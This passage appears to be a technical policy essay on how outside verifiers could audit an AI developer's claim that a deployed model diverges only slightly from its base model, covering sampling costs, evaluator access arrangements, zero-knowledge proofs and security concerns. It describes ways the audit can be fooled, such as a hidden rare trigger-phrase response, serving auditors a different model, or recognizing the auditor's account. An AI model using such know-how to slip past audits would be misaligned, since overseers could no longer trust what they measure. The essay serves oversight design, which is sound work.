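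The verifier also needs both a random sample of real requests and prompts of its own. The sample shows how the model behaves in ordinary use, but it may contain few of the situations where heavy optimization would do the most harm. The developer should freeze both models before it sees any of these prompts. Even then, the result may not carry over to other prompts. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the tested settings.

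The provider should compute log-probabilities after applying temperature and top-p, or at least disclose both settings. It should also supply everything the model generates, including hidden reasoning and the commands it sends to tools. The verifier doesn't have to score the text that tools return. A search engine, for example, returns the same results for a query whichever model wrote it, so the probabilities of those results cancel in the log ratio.

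If the provider selects among several outputs, the verifier needs to know how many it draws. The log-probabilities don't reflect the discarded outputs, as in the best-of-16 example, and the verifier can't bound the resulting error without this number.

Filters matter less if they only discard outputs. If a classifier blocks 5% of a model's answers to a prompt and the provider resamples whenever one is blocked, the filter adds 0.07 bits. The verifier still needs the blocking rate for each kind of prompt, because a filter that blocks 99.9% of answers to some request adds 10 bits for that request.

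### A worked audit

Suppose a developer claims that its deployed model diverges from its base model by at most 100 nats per trace, averaged over the requests it receives. Each request has 300 tokens, and each trace has 2,000, including reasoning. The base model's average surprisal on ordinary text is about 1 nat per token, or 2,000 nats per trace. The verifier has the access described above and uses plain Monte Carlo.

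The verifier starts with a pilot sample of 100 requests. When two models are close, the variance of the log ratio is about twice the KL divergence, so a divergence of 100 nats suggests a standard deviation of about 14 nats between traces for the same request. Differences between requests add to this. If the pilot gives an overall standard deviation of 25 nats, then by the earlier formula, 600 requests with one trace each would put the average within 2 nats.

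However, 600 requests aren't enough to support "at most 100". A behaviour that never appears in 600 traces could still occur up to 0.5% of the time, at 95% confidence. Suppose that behaviour is returning a stored trace of ordinary text. If the base model gives the trace a log-probability of −2,000 nats and the deployed model gives it nearly 0, the log ratio is about 2,000 nats, and at a rate of 0.5% it adds about 10 nats to the average. With 3,000 requests, the unseen rate falls to 0.1% and the possible addition to 2 nats. A stored trace of gibberish would have a much larger log ratio, so the verifier must either assume that the deployed model doesn't produce such traces or get the developer to block them.

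The verifier also picks 50 high-risk prompts and collects 100 traces for each, which is enough to estimate each prompt's divergence to within about 3 nats. It then measures the service's own noise by comparing the base model with itself on 200 traces. Finally, it runs Gao and colleagues' test on the audited and public services, collecting ten 50-token answers from each service to each of 25 prompts.

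| Step | Generation calls | Scoring calls | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 | 100 | 0.5 million |
| Random requests | 3,000 | 3,000 | 13.8 million |
| High-risk prompts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 23 million |
| Base model against itself | 200 | 200 | 0.9 million |
| Audited service against public service | 500 | 0 | 0.2 million |
| Total | 8,800 | 8,300 | 38.4 million |

The whole audit costs about $265 at the prices that Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1 ($3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens). If the average over the random requests were 90 nats, the statistical error would be about 0.9 nats and the allowance for unseen traces 2 nats, so the verifier could report a divergence of at most about 93 nats, which is within the budget. An average of 99 nats would be inconclusive because the upper bound would exceed the budget.

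Recovering the base model's probabilities through logit bias, with one call per token, would take about 22 billion tokens and cost about $65,000. A verifier who had only text from the deployed model and the base model's scores for that text could prove no upper bound tighter than about 2,000 nats, which is 20 times the budget.

This audit wouldn't find a response to one rare trigger phrase. If the phrase appeared in one request in 10,000 and the response had a log ratio of 2,000 nats, it would add only 0.2 nats to the average, so the developer could truthfully claim to be within budget.

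### What outside evaluators receive

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the most detailed official description of evaluator access. The Code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, agree to give evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including, as appropriate, its activations (the network's internal values), gradients, logits and chains of thought. They also agree to provide the version with the fewest safety mitigations, along with information such as the system prompt. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

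The logits and chains of thought would provide what a budget check needs from the deployed model, but the Code does not mention scoring text under a pretrained model. The version with the fewest safety mitigations can't replace the pretrained model, because the Code's example, a "helpful-only" model, has still been trained to follow instructions, though not to refuse harmful requests.

The Code relies on a comparison between models in one place, where it lets a developer skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a risk assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. Output divergence from the reference model could serve as further evidence, but the Code doesn't require it. Developers can also skip external evaluation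 if they search early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find none.

The Commission's power to demand access to models began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission might be able to use this power to request a base model that a developer has not volunteered.

Evaluators often get less access than the Code describes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed published evaluation reports and found that evaluators were often limited to querying a model and reading its output. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues also list kinds of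 access that developers could grant, including log-probabilities, logits, control over sampling, and samples from checkpoints saved during training. If those checkpoints included the pretrained model, a verifier could sample it but not score text with it, and so could prove only modest divergences.

The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes the agreements as giving the institute access to new models before and after release, which doesn't show whether that access went beyond sampling.

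Researcher access programmes mostly reduce the price of ordinary API access. OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside researchers free credits. OpenAI also let some researchers query the GPT-4 base model in 2023 and 2024, so a developer can give selected users access to a base model it otherwise withholds.

None of these arrangements, as their organizers describe them in public, promises scoring access to a base model.

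### Models used only inside a company

Developers use some models internally before release, or without ever releasing them. Outsiders can't sample these models, so the tests in earlier sections don't apply. Measuring the public model doesn't help either, because the internal one may have had more training, more tools and fewer filters.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to an outside check. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information, including how the companies used the models internally (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The companies gave METR more direct access to such information, and more editorial independence, than in its earlier external evaluations (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). When it announced the findings, METR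 (2026) explained that the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. METR could read the models' chains of thought, which would help in judging what the models were trying to do, but reasoning text without probabilities doesn't give a divergence estimate.

The Code of Practice only partly covers internal models. Developers must consider the models they are developing and using when they write their safety frameworks. But the Code requires a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may receive only the lighter evaluations required throughout development.

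A verifier of an internal budget would also need to know which models exist. Companies may use many checkpoints, each for a short time. The Code already asks developers to keep an internal registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. If a verifier could compare that registry with records of which models staff and automated agents had used, it could pick models to audit without relying on the developer to choose them.

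### The embedded-evaluator commitments of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea. On 29 September, executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

These commitments could give a verifier far more access than an API does. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak with staff. An employee who works on fine-tuning can normally score text under both the fine-tuned and the base model. If evaluators could do this too, an embedded evaluator could run the worked audit in a few days.

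Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will fund the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the level of access, the funding and the reporting structure as unanswered questions.

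Publication is also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who say that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over full reports. A budget audit should be easier to publish than most evaluations because its main result is one number with a margin of error, but a developer might object to revealing how heavily it trains its models.

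An embedded evaluator also depends on staff who are willing to explain what they know. An evaluator who doesn't hear about a second model or an extra selection step may measure the wrong system. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

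### Proposals for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only query a system will miss problems that access to its weights, activations and gradients would reveal. They also want auditors to see documents about training and deployment. For a budget check, having both models' weights removes most of the statistical difficulty, because the verifier can compute the exact divergence at each position. The verifier can also use gradients to search for prompts that make the models diverge most. Such a search might find the rare trigger phrase in the worked audit, which sampling would probably never find.

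*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the opposing case. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because outputs are direct evidence about the audited system, and it notes that this access carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice. That holds only if the auditor gets the same system as everyone else, and a provider who can recognize the auditor's account can serve it a different one. The paper's main point still applies to a budget audit, because weights alone omit the system prompt, the filters and the selection step. The verifier therefore also needs samples from the live service.

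Many proposals fall between these positions. Bucknall and Trager (2023) advocated structured access, in which outside researchers get deeper access through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their work to support the view that current APIs are too shallow and inflexible for much research and evaluation, but leaves open how to reconcile researchers' needs with the risk of theft and misuse.

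A very restricted interface would be enough to verify an optimization budget by plain Monte Carlo. The verifier submits a prompt, and the server samples a trace from the deployed model, scores it under both the deployed and base models, and returns the visible answer with a single number, the log ratio for the whole trace. The verifier never receives per-token probabilities or the hidden reasoning.

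Even an endpoint that returns only each answer's log ratio can reveal information about the developer's reward model. If a developer trains a model to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence, the optimal model's log ratio equals the reward divided by β, minus a constant for each prompt. The log ratios of several answers to the same prompt would then rank them by the developer's reward model. A stricter endpoint could return only the average and standard deviation over thousands of traces, but then the verifier couldn't look for outliers or check the arithmetic.

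In an on-site evaluation, the verifier runs the calculation on the developer's premises, and the weights never leave the site. Charnock and colleagues point to safeguards used in other industries, such as escorts, screened staff and accounts that expire automatically. The verifier can inspect the code and choose the prompts at the last moment, but still needs evidence that the weights on the test machine are the ones deployed to users.

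Attested hardware could supply some of that evidence. A processor with a protected area computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the code and data loaded into that area and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has reviewed. The Code of Practice already asks developers to use attested hardware where appropriate to protect unreleased weights, so some may already have the equipment. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. Charnock and colleagues expect that tools like these will need to become more efficient on large computations before companies can use them reliably at scale.

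### Proofs about hidden weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which binds it to specific weights without disclosing them, and then proves statements about those weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that comes close to a budget check. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to a model. The developer then proves the total log-probability that the committed model gives those texts. The proof can also cover a second committed model for comparison. If the auditor's texts are samples from the deployed model and the second model is the base, the difference between the two totals is the log ratio that plain Monte Carlo averages.

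For a 512-token text, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The auditor can check a proof in under half a second. These times are sums of benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic data, so a complete proof may take longer. At the rate for the 13-billion-parameter model, proving the 3,000 random traces under both models would take one graphics processor at least 41 days. The strongest models are probably much larger, but a developer could split the work across many processors.

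The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, so rounding error could also distort the measurement. Liang and colleagues expect this error to be small next to the changes of about 0.3 nats per token that domain-specific training produces. But a budget of 100 nats over 2,000 tokens is only 0.05 nats per token, so the verifier would first have to measure the effect of rounding on both models.

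Other proofs bound the change in the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows how a developer could prove that the difference between two committed models has a limited size, a limited rank (as in LoRA fine-tuning), or a limited number of changed weights. They note that such a proof doesn't guarantee benign behaviour. The proof also doesn't limit divergence well. In the four-token model from the section on hidden probabilities, the hidden number is 0.69 and A's weight in the output matrix is 0. Changing that one weight to 20 raises A's probability from 0.125 to 0.99999. The divergence from the original model is then 3 bits per token, or 1,500 bits over 500 such tokens. This change still passes the strictest possible limits on rank and on the number of changed weights.

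A limit on the size of the weight change can bound the change in probability of every possible output, which sampling cannot do, at least when only the output layer changes. If the model always scales its 4,096-number hidden vector to a length of 64, and fine-tuning changes only the output matrix, moving each token's row by a distance of at most 0.001, then no logit can change by more than 0.064 and no log-probability by more than 0.128 nats. But the log-probability of a 500-token output could still change by up to 64 nats, and the effects of changes in earlier layers are much harder to bound.

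The size proof also has a weakness, which is that it can run too few checks. Each check multiplies the weight change by a random vector of +1s and −1s and tests whether the result is small. Shang and colleagues' formula requires fewer checks as the permitted size grows, and only one for a limit of 10 and an error rate of 1%. A change twice as large as allowed, spread over many weights, would then pass about 90% of the time. The error is in their soundness argument, which uses an upper bound on the probability of a large result as if it were a lower bound. Running 1,000 checks would fix the problem in this example.

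*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a developer produced its final weights from a public starting model by a stated training procedure. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a similar proof for LoRA that keeps the pretrained weights and the training data private. Such proofs could show that the deployed model descends from the claimed base model, but an approved procedure can still move a model a long way. Producing them can also be slow. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed 882 seconds for each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

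### When the audited model is not the one users get

A developer could report accurate numbers for the wrong model. It could connect the audit endpoint to a lightly tuned model and serve users a heavily optimized one, or replace the model after the audit. It could also present a partly fine-tuned model as the base, so that the measured divergence covers only the last stage of training.

The verifier can test for the first kind of substitution with answers from ordinary user accounts. Suppose the developer submits the base model from the four-token example for audit but serves users the deployed one. The audited divergence is then zero. Under the audited model, its own answers average 1.75 bits of surprise per token, but the public answers average 2.625 bits. Over 500 tokens, the gap is about 437 bits, which the verifier would notice after a few answers. A developer could evade the test by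 serving a different model whose answers have the same average surprise, or by serving stored answers that the audited model wrote.

A false base model is harder to detect. The best protection is for the developer to publish a dated commitment to the pretrained weights before fine-tuning begins. A proof of training could then connect that commitment to the deployed model. Neither would catch a developer who steered the model during pretraining by choosing the training text.

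| Option | What it connects to the reported numbers | How a substitution could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own scoring endpoint | Nothing the verifier can check | The developer runs another model behind the endpoint |
| Comparison with public answers | The service that users query | The difference is too small to detect, or the provider recognizes the test |
| On-site evaluation | The weights and code the verifier inspects | Other weights serve users, or replace these after the visit |
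| Embedded evaluator | Deployment records and staff accounts over time | The developer withholds records, or staff don't speak freely |
| Attested hardware | The exact program and weights on one machine | The provider sends some requests to other machines |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the log ratio | Weights that the developer fixed in advance | Users get answers from other weights |
| Proof of limited weight change or of training | The audited model and its base | Users get answers from other weights |

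Attestation would be most useful if every answer to a user came with a signature that let anyone check that the audited program produced it. Proofs that a committed model produced a given output would allow the same check without special hardware, but they take far more computation per answer. Until a provider offers one of these, the verifier can combine weaker checks, such as auditing on site and then collecting public answers at irregular intervals.

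### The developers' security objections

Developers have good reasons to be careful with log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues used them to recover the output layers of two OpenAI models, and Charnock and colleagues list this attack among the risks of deeper evaluator access.

If the endpoint reported probabilities token by token, the worked audit would return 16.6 million from each model, about as many as an attacker needs to find the size of a 4,096-number hidden vector. Limiting only the number of probabilities returned therefore wouldn't protect the developer. But the attack needs thousands of probabilities after each prefix, and the audit gives only one, so an endpoint that scores only text the server has sampled prevents the attack. An endpoint that returns one log ratio per trace reveals even less.

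Distillation is a smaller concern at this scale. The audit collects 8,300 full traces, about 1% of the number DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. The Code of Practice recommends limits on output rates to protect unreleased weights, and an audit of this size could run under a strict limit.

Developers might also worry about misuse of the base model, which has had no safety training. Scoring access is safer than sampling access, because an endpoint that only scores the deployed model's outputs can't generate new text. Developers already give some evaluators helpful-only models, which are more useful to a malicious person.

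Reuters reports that the companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion include having company employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once. Observation protects the developer's secrets but also reveals which prompts the evaluator is testing, so the developer should freeze its models before the evaluation starts. For a budget check, a developer with these concerns could instead offer a narrow scoring endpoint on attested hardware, so that an outside team could get the numbers it needs without working on site.

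The developer also needs staff time to build the endpoint, keep the base model available for as long as the budget applies, and answer the verifier's questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a single liaison and adopting common standards to reduce the time spent negotiating. They think developers can probably manage the security and staffing problems, and that the benefits of wider access for external evaluations might outweigh the drawbacks.
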